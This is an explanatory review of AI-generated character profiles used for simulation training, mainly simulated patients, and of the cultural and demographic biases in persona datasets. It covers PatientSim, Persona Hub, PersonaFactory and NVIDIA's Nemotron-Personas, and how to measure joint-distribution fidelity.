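# AI-Generated Character Profiles and Simulation Training Across Cultures

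## What are AI-generated character profiles, and how are they used in training?

A character profile, or persona, is a written description of a fictional person for a language model to play. For example, a student nurse types or speaks to the model, and it answers as that person. This is one form of simulation training, in which people practise a skill with a simulated person or situation before, or instead of, practising with real people. Much of the research comes from medicine, where the simulated person is usually a patient. But *Deep Persona* (2026) describes simulated clients on whom clinicians rehearse suicide-risk assessment, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) mentions simulated pupils for teachers to tutor. The teachers complained that the pupils' language was too complex for real learners.

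Profiles vary a good deal in what they contain. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* lists characteristics, levels of expertise, behavioural tendencies and goals. Here is an invented one for a patient in an emergency department:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Helen Marsh |
| Age and sex | 68, female |
| Occupation | Retired school secretary |
| Living situation | Widow; lives alone; one son, two hours away by car |
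| Insurance | Medicare Advantage plan |
| Reason for visit | Tightness in the chest since the morning |
| Medical history | High blood pressure for nine years |
| Manner | Cheerful; plays her symptoms down |
| Goal | To be home by the evening |

The persona prompt gives the model this profile and tells it to answer as Helen Marsh, usually with some rules of conduct, such as keeping answers short. A persona dataset is a collection of profiles released for reuse, often thousands or millions. People write some profiles by hand, drawing on web pages, novels or their own knowledge. For others, they give a language model a few details and let it invent the rest. Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Individual to Society* that this produces variety easily but needs human supervision for quality. They also distinguish profiles written as descriptions, like the one above, from profiles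 written as sample dialogue. Descriptions set out the basic facts plainly but can miss deeper context.

The source setting of a profile or tool is the society it was built for, and the target setting is the society where learners later use it. When the two differ, entries that tie a character to the source setting start to matter. For example, Helen Marsh's profile never uses the word "American", but it mentions Medicare Advantage, a US insurance scheme, so she almost certainly lives in the United States.

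### From actors to language models

The practice is much older than language models. According to *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, Howard Barrows, a medical educator in Los Angeles, introduced "programmed patients" in 1963 because students wanted to try out their skills before using them on live patients. Programmed patients are people trained to portray a patient in a realistic and repeatable way. They are now usually called standardised or simulated patients, and many teachers treat the two words as synonyms. *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, by Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017), distinguishes between them. A "standardised" patient in a high-stakes exam has to perform nearly identically for every candidate, while a "simulated" patient in ordinary teaching can respond more freely to the learner. Health professions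 around the world now use the method, though it became common in Germany, Austria and Switzerland only after 2000, according to *Simulated patients in medical education*.

The written case given to an actor is effectively a character profile. Lewis and colleagues ask that it include the situation and backstory, the medical history, the person's affect and demeanour, the symptoms to simulate and the cues to respond to. They also ask case writers to work from authentic problems, involve subject experts, pilot the case and avoid stereotyping marginalised groups. The actor fills in any details the case leaves out, and can afterwards tell the student how the encounter felt from the patient's side. An actor who lives in the target setting will presumably draw those details from life there, and so correct a case written abroad, whereas a language model has only its training data to draw on.

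*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) describes actors as highly realistic but costly to recruit, train and maintain. Scripted computer patients, the earlier alternative, were also expensive. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025) cite a survey in which 85 per cent of custom-built ones cost more than US$10,000 per case and took over 16 months to produce. Their own language-model patients needed a one-page case description and a general prompt. A conversation cost an average of 51 cents with GPT-4.0-Turbo, a now-outdated OpenAI model, and 2 cents with its predecessor.

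Physicians in that study rated the dialogues 4.7 out of 6 for authenticity. They marked the patient as wordy or odd in its vocabulary in 93 of 180 ratings, as too agreeable in 56, and as untroubled by a clinician's poor performance in 32. Even a perfect profile would not fix these problems, because they concern how the model plays the part. Learners notice a similar problem, which *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) calls an "empathy gap", in which the dialogue is fluent but the relationship feels wrong.

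For now, virtual patients based on large language models mostly supplement actors, and research on them is recent. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies, 26 of them from 2024 and 2025. The studies came from 13 countries or regions, led by the United States with six, Germany with five and Japan with three. The review excluded publications in languages other than English, so the real spread may be wider. Yet 22 of the 23 studies that tested the patients in practice used OpenAI's GPT models, so students in different countries were mostly talking to the same few models.

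### One system, from hospital record to conversation

Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), most of them at South Korean institutions, designed *PatientSim* to simulate a first visit to an emergency department. It is a good system to follow from start to finish because they published the prompts as well as the results.

The researchers began with MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-IV-ED, two databases of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and their accompanying discharge notes. They say no other public source offers the same clinical detail. They kept visits with a single diagnosis and chose five conditions that a doctor can plausibly recognise from conversation alone: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, intestinal obstruction and stroke. They dropped any record that lacked the patient's race, marital status or insurance.

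Next, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the discharge notes and extracted items such as occupation, alcohol use and present symptoms. When a note lacked details about how the patient lived, the model made up plausible ones. It also scored how well each profile fitted its diagnosis, and the team discarded the poor matches. The final set had 170 profiles of 24 items each.

A record of this kind holds facts about a patient and very little about manner, so the team added four axes:

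- personality, with six types: impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, verbose and neutral
- language proficiency, with three levels
- recall of medical history, high or low
- confusion, high or normal.

Six personalities, three language levels and two levels of recall make 36 combinations. The 37th profile is a severely confused patient, whose other traits are fixed because severe confusion tends to mask them. Kyung and colleagues considered basing the personalities on the Big Five, psychology's best-known scheme for describing personality, which rates a person, usually by questionnaire, on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They judged these traits too broad, with only an indirect effect on a consultation, and instead chose types of behaviour that a doctor would see directly.

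The persona prompt combines the profile, descriptions of the four axes and a list of rules. The patient must reveal details gradually, avoid naming the diagnosis and keep to three sentences at a time, or eight if verbose. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answers the doctor's questions in character. When another language model played the doctor, its five best guesses included the right diagnosis in 71 per cent of consultations with neutral patients, but only 38 per cent with overly positive ones, who play down their symptoms. Four clinicians then held 108 conversations with the simulator and rated it 3.89 out of 4 on average.

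The engineering so far is careful, but several steps implicitly tie the profiles to a particular setting. The patients come from Boston records, so 62 per cent of the profiles carry the label "White" and about half list Medicare, which means nothing in a country that pays for care in another way. The symptoms come from clinicians' notes, so a Boston doctor has already rephrased, in English, what the patient said about pain or breathlessness. When the model fills a gap about work or drinking, its input includes the patient's race, marital status and insurance. Whatever the model associates with those labels can enter the profile, and models do tend to repeat certain patterns when they invent people.

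Language is another such step. The three levels come from the Common European Framework of Reference, which can describe ability in any language, but PatientSim's prompts apply it only to English. A "basic" patient is someone who struggles with English in an English-speaking hospital. The language axis has no setting for a farmer with little schooling who speaks the local language fluently but finds the doctor's vocabulary unfamiliar. Language was also the weakest part of the simulation. Four of the five conversations that disappointed the clinicians involved patients with low proficiency.

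The prompt defines the baseline, "neutral", as concise, direct answers with no noticeable emotion, which reflects a view of how an ordinary patient sounds. The format also assumes one patient who speaks for herself, so it cannot include a daughter who answers first. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites workshops across Latin America that led to a design framework that treats the family as the decision-maker.

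Finally, the model adds details that are not in the profile, as Llama 3.3 70B did in about 39 per cent of its factual sentences. Clinicians rated the plausibility of these additions 3.91 out of 4, but they were judging fit with the profile and the conversation so far. Their ratings don't show what details a patient in another country would have given.

PatientSim may still be a good simulator of a Boston emergency department, though Kyung and colleagues warn that reliance on MIMIC may limit how far their findings generalise. The problem is that other projects can reuse its design choices. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that explain discharge instructions to patients, modelled several of its criteria for a convincing simulated patient on PatientSim's.

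### Culture, nationality and language

Calling PatientSim's source setting "American" is a simplification, because its 170 profiles include patients whom the hospital recorded as Cape Verdean, Russian and Salvadoran. Nationality is a legal tie to a state, while many societies may share a language. Culture is harder to define, but it is roughly the meanings, habits and expectations that people learn from those around them.

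Researchers who study language models seldom define culture. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined it. The papers used measurable proxies instead. By their count, 37 of 90 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. Far fewer treated class, religion or caste as cultures in their own right.

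Bui and colleagues illustrate what gets lost with a medical question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, someone who looks after villagers' health in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, or an Argentine patient in Buenos Aires. These people share most of a language but differ in their beliefs about health, their clinical norms and the care they can get. Country labels have problems too. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 tests of cultural competence and criticised six for treating national groups as cultures. One of the six put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

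It is reasonable to use language or country as a proxy for culture. Language is always present in a conversation, while a patient's beliefs and local guidelines have to be spelled out, and data mostly come sorted by country. Adilazuarda and colleagues accept that regional proxies are useful in practice, and AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among several. *CuBEs* (2026), which uses country as a proxy, acknowledges that this risks flattening differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity. Proxies do the most harm when readers forget which one a study used. Writing "from Mexico" in a profile, prompting the model in Spanish and describing a particular Oaxacan household are three separate interventions, and a result for one is not evidence about the others. Sometimes a study cannot distinguish between them. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026)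 varied language and country label separately, but two of its conditions for Nigeria were identical because the survey language there is English.

Researchers who want to know whether a model answers like people in a given country tend to turn first to the World Values Survey. It has run since 1981 in more than 120 countries, and its eighth wave covers 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' page *WVS World Values Survey*. It asks about topics such as trust in others, confidence in institutions and gender equality, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Its joint dataset with the European Values Study for 2017 to 2022 holds answers from over 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to that study's *new dataset versions*. The data are very useful for studying what people tell an interviewer about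 their values, but they don't show how those people talk to a nurse.

This literature also often uses the term WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, for the societies that psychology has studied far out of proportion to their share of the world's population. These societies are also over-represented in the text from which language models learn. The imbalance can also affect the tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that one benchmark of moral judgement treats a theory built on WEIRD samples as universal.

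### Three links between a profile and a better clinician

Suppose a nursing school in Oaxaca adopts a simulator from abroad. For the training to work as intended, the profile must describe a plausible patient at a clinic in Oaxaca, and the model must behave as such a person would. The student must then do better with real patients, which educators call transfer of training.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. A model might play Helen Marsh perfectly, and the student might become very good with patients like her, but few people in Oaxaca resemble her. Or the model may not behave like the person described, even if the profile is correct. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. American medical professionals leaned slightly towards adapting, while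 their German and Spanish colleagues did not. Language models given profiles with the matching profession and country did not reproduce this difference. The last link can fail if the student only gets good at typing questions to a patient they cannot see.

Learners can gain something even from a poor simulation, such as the habit of asking about allergies, so better scores after training do not show that the character was accurate. A convincing character is also not evidence that anybody learned from it.

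The middle link, whether simulated patients behave like real ones, has the most evidence, but the comparison is often with actors. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* compares model-generated patients with human simulated patients, whose dialogue it describes as an imperfect proxy for that of real patients. The last link, whether trainees learn from the simulation, has had much less attention. *EmoPatient* (2026) cites prospective and randomised studies that report measurable benefits for clinical decision-making. But no students took part in the evaluation of PatientSim, and in the study by Cook and colleagues the investigators played the clinicians. Of the 23 studies in which Zeng and colleagues found simulated patients in practical use, five measured learning objectively.

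## What kind of people do models invent when no culture is specified?

Suppose a nurse educator asks a model for "a 45-year-old patient with chest pain" and specifies nothing else. The model still has to supply a name, a job and a home town. It generates text a piece at a time, selecting each piece from continuations that its training made more or less probable. The details it adds therefore tend to be ones that often appeared alongside similar words in the training text. If much of that text is English and American, the model may well produce a patient called Michael from Ohio, because the request doesn't specify a different culture.

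The invented people can also be less varied than the people in the training text. If 70 per cent of the accountants in that text are men, a model that always picks the likelier option will make every accountant a man. Developers usually add some randomness to the choice, which helps, but each profile tends to come from a separate request, so the model has no record of how many male accountants it has already written. After the initial training, developers also train models further to make their answers more useful or less offensive, which can change the defaults again.

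Gaps of this kind are hard to avoid. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) says they arise because large real-world datasets are too fragmented to assemble into realistic whole people. A model filled similar gaps in the discharge notes used for PatientSim.

### Five models and 826 questionnaires

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave models answers to a personality questionnaire but no demographic information. They used a short version of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, with 24 yes-or-no questions such as whether the person is talkative or would worry about being in debt. It yields four scores from 0 to 6: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (which goes with aggression and antisocial behaviour) and a "lie" score for people who make themselves look good. Each of five models received 826 completed questionnaires in English and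 turned every one into a person with a biography, age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. The team ran this ten times per model, and the results changed little between runs.

An earlier version of GPT-4o produced all the questionnaire answers while simulating a group modelled on Spanish university students, 655 women and 171 men with an average age of about 19. The answers never mention Spain, so the five models could hardly have inferred the country. The people they invented were on average 28 to 32 years old, worked in fields such as finance, technology and design, and lived mostly in large American cities, with London the only exception.

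| Model | White | Agnostic | Christian | Conservative | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 84.7% | 12.9% | 0.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.6% | 91.1% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0% | 23.2% | 76.3% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.1% | 36.9% | 61.2% | 42.9% | 22.0% |

Black people made up less than 1 per cent of every model's output, and Amidei and colleagues found no Muslims or Jews. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to invent many non-white people, and 35 per cent of all the people it invented were Asian. The researchers call the overall pattern a WEIRD bias, which seems fair.

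But the default person differs between models. GPT-3.5 produced mostly women, while Llama 3.2 3B produced none. The Llama models produced Christians and a good number of conservatives, while the other three produced agnostics in the political centre or to the left of it. A team that switched models could go from a mostly female, agnostic cast to an entirely male, mostly Christian one with the same prompt.

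There is also no correct answer when a model has to invent the person who filled in an anonymous questionnaire, so an agnostic accountant in Minneapolis is a reasonable choice. Problems become apparent only when a model invents hundreds of people who are nearly alike, or when the accountant appears in a training tool meant for somewhere else.

The team also built a random control. They calculated how often the answer to each question was "true", then drew 826 new sets of answers at those rates, one question at a time. This keeps the averages but removes the links between one person's answers, so a random respondent may be talkative in one answer and mostly quiet in another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of whether a person's answers to related questions agree, was 0.98 for extraversion in the original questionnaires and 0.03 in the random ones. When the models answered the questionnaire again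 as the people they had invented, alpha was between 0.95 and 1.00, so the invented people kept a coherent personality.

Amidei and colleagues report no demographics, such as race or religion, for the control, so we don't know whether scrambled answers or a blank questionnaire would also lead to white agnostics in Chicago. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the skew came from the personality answers and how much the models would have added anyway.

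The demographics of the invented people depended partly on the questionnaire answers. In two further sets of runs, the team altered the questionnaires to give everyone the highest possible score for neuroticism or for psychoticism. High neuroticism had moderate effects, such as raising Claude's share of women from 88 to 98 per cent. High psychoticism changed some populations almost completely. The non-binary share rose from 29 to 89 per cent with GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 per cent with Claude. Claude's share of white people also fell from 62 to 6 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B's population instead became 94 per cent male and 80 per cent atheist, while GPT-3.5's gender mix hardly changed.

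For example, GPT-4o used the original answers to one questionnaire to invent Alex Morgan, a heterosexual woman who works as a freelance writer in Boston. With neuroticism at its highest, it turned the same answers into Alex, a male freelance writer in Portland, Oregon. With psychoticism at its highest, it turned them into Alex Carter, a non-binary freelance artist, also in Portland. All three characters are white and agnostic.

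Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models associate a minority with an antisocial trait. The models may have reacted more to unconventional answers than to antisocial ones, since several of the questions behind the score are about following rules, taking strange drugs and whether marriage is old-fashioned. Either way, the models responded to a description of someone's temperament by adding an identity that nobody had requested. An educator who adds "distrustful" or "ignores advice" to a patient's description could unintentionally change the patient's gender or religion too.

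The difficult characters also came out milder than intended. The altered questionnaires all had the maximum psychoticism score of 6, but when the models answered the questions again in character, the characters Llama 3.2 3B had made from them averaged 2.75 and Claude's averaged 5.51.

### Newer models and other prompts

These models all date from 2024 and have newer successors, so the percentages do not describe what a current model would write. Newer models still invent details about people, though. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received three facts about a person and was asked to do tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. Depending on the model, between 35 and 49 per cent of its claims about the person went beyond what the three facts supported.

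The share of unsupported claims is not exactly an error rate, because describing a stranger's flat requires some invention. Most of the unsupported claims were plain inventions rather than stereotypes about a job or a group, which made up about a tenth of all claims. The figures don't show which nationality or religion the models assumed.

The default person is not always white, either. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium generate over 1.5 million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, then compared them with official labour statistics. On average, white workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9. Asian workers were overrepresented by 12 points and Hispanic workers by 17, and nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic.

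It is hard to say why this differs so much from GPT-4o's 99 per cent. The prompt named a country and a job, and the models were different. Later training by the developers may also play a part, although van der Linden and colleagues suspect the companies share the causes, because similar patterns appear in models from the United States, China and France. Both studies found little variety. Within an occupation, the profiles varied less than the real workforce, and the models tended to give a whole occupation one gender. A figure from one prompt and model evidently doesn't carry over to another, so a team building a simulator has to count its own profiles.

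### When the model chooses the country

Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, gave the model a set of values and let it decide where such a person might live. They took ten variables from the World Values Survey, among them religiosity, trust in other people, national pride, happiness and tolerance of outsiders. Each variable has between two and four levels, and the number of possible combinations is

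4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 93,312.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, generated one character for each combination of values. It was prompted to include a country or region plausible for those values.

The model placed 17.5 per cent of these people in the United States, 8.7 per cent in Poland, 6.1 per cent in Mexico and 5.5 per cent in Germany. India received 3.3 per cent, slightly less than Sweden. China received 0.23 per cent (about 215 of the 93,312 people) and Ethiopia received 0.07 per cent.

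Comparing these shares with each country's population would be unfair because every combination of values appears exactly once, however rare it is in life. A deeply religious person who finds abortion always justifiable counts as much as a type that millions of people share. If most people in a large country held one of a few hundred combinations, a perfectly accurate model might assign that country only a few hundred profiles. So the shares show which countries the model tends to assign when given only values, not how badly it under-represents India or China. Greco and colleagues say that this link between values and countries comes from the model and may reflect its training data.

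They suggest weighting each combination by how common it is. A more direct test would start from real survey respondents, for example by taking the values of someone interviewed in China and checking how often the model places that person in China.

About 68 per cent of the people were in their thirties and 31 per cent in their forties. Treating all combinations of values as equally common does not obviously explain these ages. Only 0.03 per cent, or about 28 people, were in their sixties, like Helen Marsh, who is 68. More than a fifth of the people worked in education, and 0.17 per cent were outside the labour force. For an emergency department simulator, the shortage of pensioners might matter more than the missing countries.

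The team repeated the work with two other small models. When each invented person had to state a continent, a type of area and a level of education, all three models most often produced urban, university-educated people. These were Europeans for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5-9B, and North Americans for Llama 3.1 8B. The survey answers were fairly close to those of real people in the matching groups, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 1 would mean identical distributions. A set of profiles can therefore do reasonably well on a values survey even when almost nobody in it is over 50.

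### Profiles of nobody in particular

Greco and colleagues left the country open to see what the model would do, but many researchers leave the population open without giving a reason. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used character profiles, published at leading AI and language-technology venues between 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 27 (43 per cent) aimed at an undifferentiated general population, while only 8 per cent targeted people from a particular place and 5 per cent a healthcare population. In the main text, 22 studies (35 per cent) discussed whether their profiles were representative, and about half mentioned no demographic attribute. Gender came up in 25 studies, but language and economic status in only five each.

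A third of the studies reused an existing dataset unchanged, and so adopted its assumptions about who people are. The review covered AI conferences and searched for the word "persona", so it probably missed most work on simulated patients. Practice in medical education could be better or worse than what the review found.

Batzner and colleagues turned their review into a checklist with six headings:

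- application: the task and the setting
- population: whom the profiles stand for, and which attributes they include
- data source: where the profiles come from
- ecological validity: whether the people and the interaction resemble real use
- reproducibility: whether the code and the full dataset are public
- generalisability: comparisons with other methods and groups, and openness about funding, limitations and the authors' own backgrounds.

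None of the 63 studies included a statement about how the authors' backgrounds might have shaped their choices. A checklist can't make a profile accurate, but a nursing school in Oaxaca that found "emergency patients in Boston" under "population" would know which patients the profile was meant to represent.

The best-known large collection has no such population. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built it, Persona Hub, at the technology company Tencent and describe it in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They started with a huge collection of web pages and asked a language model who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each text. For example, a guideline on giving injections to children yields a paediatric nurse. This method misses people who are hardly visible on the web, and Ge and colleagues give children, beggars and film crews as examples. So they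 asked the model who might be in a close relationship with each person, and repeated this step up to six times. This step leads from the nurse to a chronically ill child, and from a shelter worker to a beggar.

Removing near-duplicates left 1,015,863,523 profiles. The researchers compare this to 13 per cent of the world's population, but the collection resembles that population only in size. The profiles were meant to draw varied training material out of a language model, such as mathematics problems that a lorry driver or a chemist might pose. A second very similar farmer adds nothing to that variety, so it makes sense to delete him, but such deletions make common kinds of people rarer in the collection than they are in life. People with little presence on the web enter the collection only if the model connects them to someone more visible.

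Most descriptions are also only one or two sentences long. The paediatric nurse's description gives her job and her duty of care but not her country. The model that later plays her has to supply one, which brings back the defaults that Amidei and colleagues observed.

The mix of people in the profiles matters little when they are used only to write mathematics problems, but it is crucial when they are used to simulate survey respondents, as *Polypersona* (2025) did with several thousand of them. Collections have also kept growing. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records, roughly one for every person alive, but the number alone is no evidence that any record matches a real person.

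### Quotas by country

Developers could decide in advance how many people come from each country. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) did roughly this, setting a quota for each of 177 countries and listing 599 regions within them and 575 occupations. Three openly available models then wrote the profiles. Each profile includes a background, a sample message and a detailed account of how the person types. A fourth model checked every profile for coherence, plausibility and stereotypes, and passed about 95 per cent of them. The final bank has 743,010 profiles.

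This works for coverage. China has 26,109 profiles, or 3.5 per cent of the bank, compared with 0.23 per cent when gpt-oss-20B was given no culture. Indonesia and India have similar numbers. A clear instruction overrides the default, so models are not limited to producing Americans.

However, quotas don't determine what the people in each country are like. In early trials, Doan and colleagues found that the models tended to make Swiss people watchmakers or software engineers, and put too many people from Eastern Europe and Asia in farming. They solved this by drawing each person's occupation independently of region and forbidding the models to change it. That removes the stereotype, but also any real connection between where people live and what they do. Farming employs a far larger share of people in Ethiopia than in Switzerland, and a bank of profiles built this way can't reflect that. The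 early profiles exaggerated the differences between countries (caricature), and the corrected ones probably understate them (flattening). Drawing profiles from census data is meant to preserve connections like the one between region and occupation.

A model still guesses the rest of each profile. Given "Mexico", an age and a job, it fills in hobbies, turns of phrase and cultural references from its training data, much as it would have filled in the country if none had been specified. The checking model reported a serious risk of stereotyping in only 0.2 per cent of profiles. But it is also a language model, and if it learned the same mistaken picture of a country, it will accept a mistaken profile as plausible. The team had collected 11 expert responses in nine languages, but these concerned conversations rewritten in the characters' voices and did not test whether a Mexican profile resembles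 anyone in Mexico.

The bank also has familiar gaps. The average age is 39.6, and only 8 per cent of the people have low digital fluency. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their people are younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than a representative population. This is not a great problem for their purpose, which is to make AI training conversations less uniform. They state that the profiles are not claims about how people of any nationality communicate. When they compared the conversations with those of real chatbot users, the patterns matched by language but not by country.

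The school in Oaxaca could filter this bank for Mexico and would probably get thousands of profiles, but it would still need someone who knows the local patients to read them.

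## Do profiles built from national statistics remove the bias?

PersonaFactory's quotas set how many people came from each country, but its developers had to remove the link between region and occupation to keep stereotypes out. Statistical offices publish figures on such links, such as how schooling varies with age or how many women drive lorries. A developer can draw each person's basic facts from those figures and leave only the writing to a language model. The chip maker NVIDIA built its free Nemotron-Personas collection this way.

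According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas*, the collection covers the United States, Japan, India, Singapore, Brazil, France, South Korea, El Salvador, Vietnam and Belgium, which together have about 2.4 billion inhabitants. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 editions in different languages or scripts. The collection doesn't cover Mexico or any African country, so the nursing school in Oaxaca would find only Salvadoran profiles in Spanish.

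### From census table to life story

Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe four stages, which are the same for every country:

1. The software draws a score for each of the Big Five personality traits from a bell curve with an average of 50. It turns the score into one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and attaches a stock description.
2. A statistical model draws the person's age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and place of residence. It is a probabilistic graphical model, which is a map of which attributes depend on which, with probabilities from official tables. It might draw an age first, for example, and then a marital status at the rates for that age.
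3. A language model reads all this and writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies.
4. A further request to a language model produces short descriptions of the person at work, on holiday, in the kitchen and so on.

The second stage is needed because drawing each attribute separately produces impossible profiles, such as Meyer and Corneil's example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years.

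Only part of each profile comes from official figures. NVIDIA's larger Korean edition, *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended*, draws on national health check-ups and has fields for blood pressure, smoking and drinking. But a language model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, writes the passage on how the person approaches medical care, the part that matters most for a simulated patient. NVIDIA also says the personality traits are based on South Korean distributions, although none of the data it lists is about personality.

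There is a good case for building profiles from national statistics. When NVIDIA had a language model invent Americans without them, it got the spread of ages wrong, as well as how education varies with place and sex. In the earlier experiment, gpt-oss-20B also invented almost nobody in their sixties. According to figures in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026), a third of the adults in the Korean set are 60 or older, so somebody like Helen Marsh would be easy to find there.

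NVIDIA offers the profiles mainly as raw material for training AI models and does not claim that they can stand in for patients. But they are easy to reuse as characters. In Hugging Face's tutorial *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics*, a developer filters the Korean set by occupation, region or age and gives the chosen profile to a model as its instructions.

### Why matching totals is not enough

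A marginal distribution is how common each attribute is on its own, such as the share of women or the share of drivers. A joint distribution is how often attributes occur together in the same person, such as the share of people who are both women and drivers. A dataset can get every marginal distribution right and still get the joint distribution wrong. Here is an invented town of 100 workers, with two invented datasets that are supposed to represent it:

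| | Male drivers | Female drivers | Male clerks | Female clerks | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Dataset A | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 0.4 |
| Dataset B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Every row has 50 men, 50 women, 50 drivers and 50 clerks, so checking the totals would not reveal a problem. But men make up 80 per cent of drivers in the town, 70 per cent in dataset A and 50 per cent in dataset B.

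Cramér's V, in the last column, measures how strongly two attributes go together, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (the strongest possible). It compares the count in each cell with the count to expect if the attributes had no connection:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of people, and k is the number of rows or columns in the table of counts, whichever is smaller. In the town, the expected count in each of the four cells is 25, and each actual count differs from it by 15. So χ² is 4 × 15² / 25 = 36, and V is √(36 / 100) = 0.6.

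Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, uses V, with a small correction, to ask how much of a real connection survives in a synthetic dataset:

R_V = V(synthetic) / V(reference)

Dataset A scores 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and dataset B scores 0. Bae flags any score below 0.7. That threshold is a rule of thumb, as Bae acknowledges, so a score just below it is little more concerning than one just above it.

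### One million Koreans

Bae applied this to the standard Korean edition of Nemotron-Personas, which holds one million adults aged 19 to 99. The simplest totals match official statistics very well. The share of each sex is within 0.1 percentage points, provincial shares are off by 0.06 points on average, and ages are also close. Education is less accurate, as the share of people with a bachelor's degree is 7.1 points too high.

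Bae used the dataset card, the developer's description of the dataset, to decide which combinations to test. In it, NVIDIA states that sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently, and that the model leaves out interactions between them. If an engineering degree leads men into factories much more often than it leads women there, a model without interactions can't represent that.

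Taken literally, the statement is consistent with profiles that include the right number of women among lorry drivers, because sex may influence occupation on its own. A user can't tell from it how large the errors are or exactly where they fall, so somebody has to compare the profiles with real figures.

Bae sorted the 2,120 job titles in the profiles into the nine main groups of Korea's official classification. The connection between sex and occupation had a V of 0.209 in the profiles and 0.362 in the official employment figures:

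R_V = 0.209 / 0.362 ≈ 0.58

The profiles therefore keep a bit more than half of the real connection, by this measure. The shares of women in some of the groups show what has gone missing:

| Occupation group | Women in the profiles | Women in official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Machine operators and drivers | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Professionals | 49.0% | 48.3% |
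| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Elementary occupations | 42.7% | 51.4% |

This is flattening, since the work of men and women differs less in the profiles than it does in Korea. Some educators may legitimately prefer a cast with more female managers, but a user who has read that the profiles reflect real distributions would not know that anyone had made that choice.

The ratio of 0.58 depends on how the job titles are sorted. For example, Korea's current classification counts building guards as elementary workers, while the language models Bae consulted put them in services. When Bae reviewed 757 job titles by hand, the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the threshold. Bae was the only reviewer and could see the automatic labels while working.

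In another check, Bae randomly changed up to 20 per cent of the group assignments, and the ratio stayed below 0.7 every time. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because random errors weaken almost any connection and so could hardly have pushed the ratio up. The pattern in the table is better evidence, and it matters much more than whether the dataset narrowly passes or fails. It barely changed under the hand-checked labels, with women still making up 29 per cent of machine operators and drivers, for instance.

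The profiles reproduced the link between field of study and occupation less well. V was 0.080 in the profiles and 0.236 in a survey of Korean graduates, a ratio of 0.34. In the survey, 79.5 per cent of health and welfare graduates worked as professionals, compared with 44.3 per cent in the profiles. The survey dates from 2018 and covers recent graduates, so it isn't an ideal match for profiles of all ages. But limiting the profiles to graduates aged 23 to 26 did not shrink the largest gaps.

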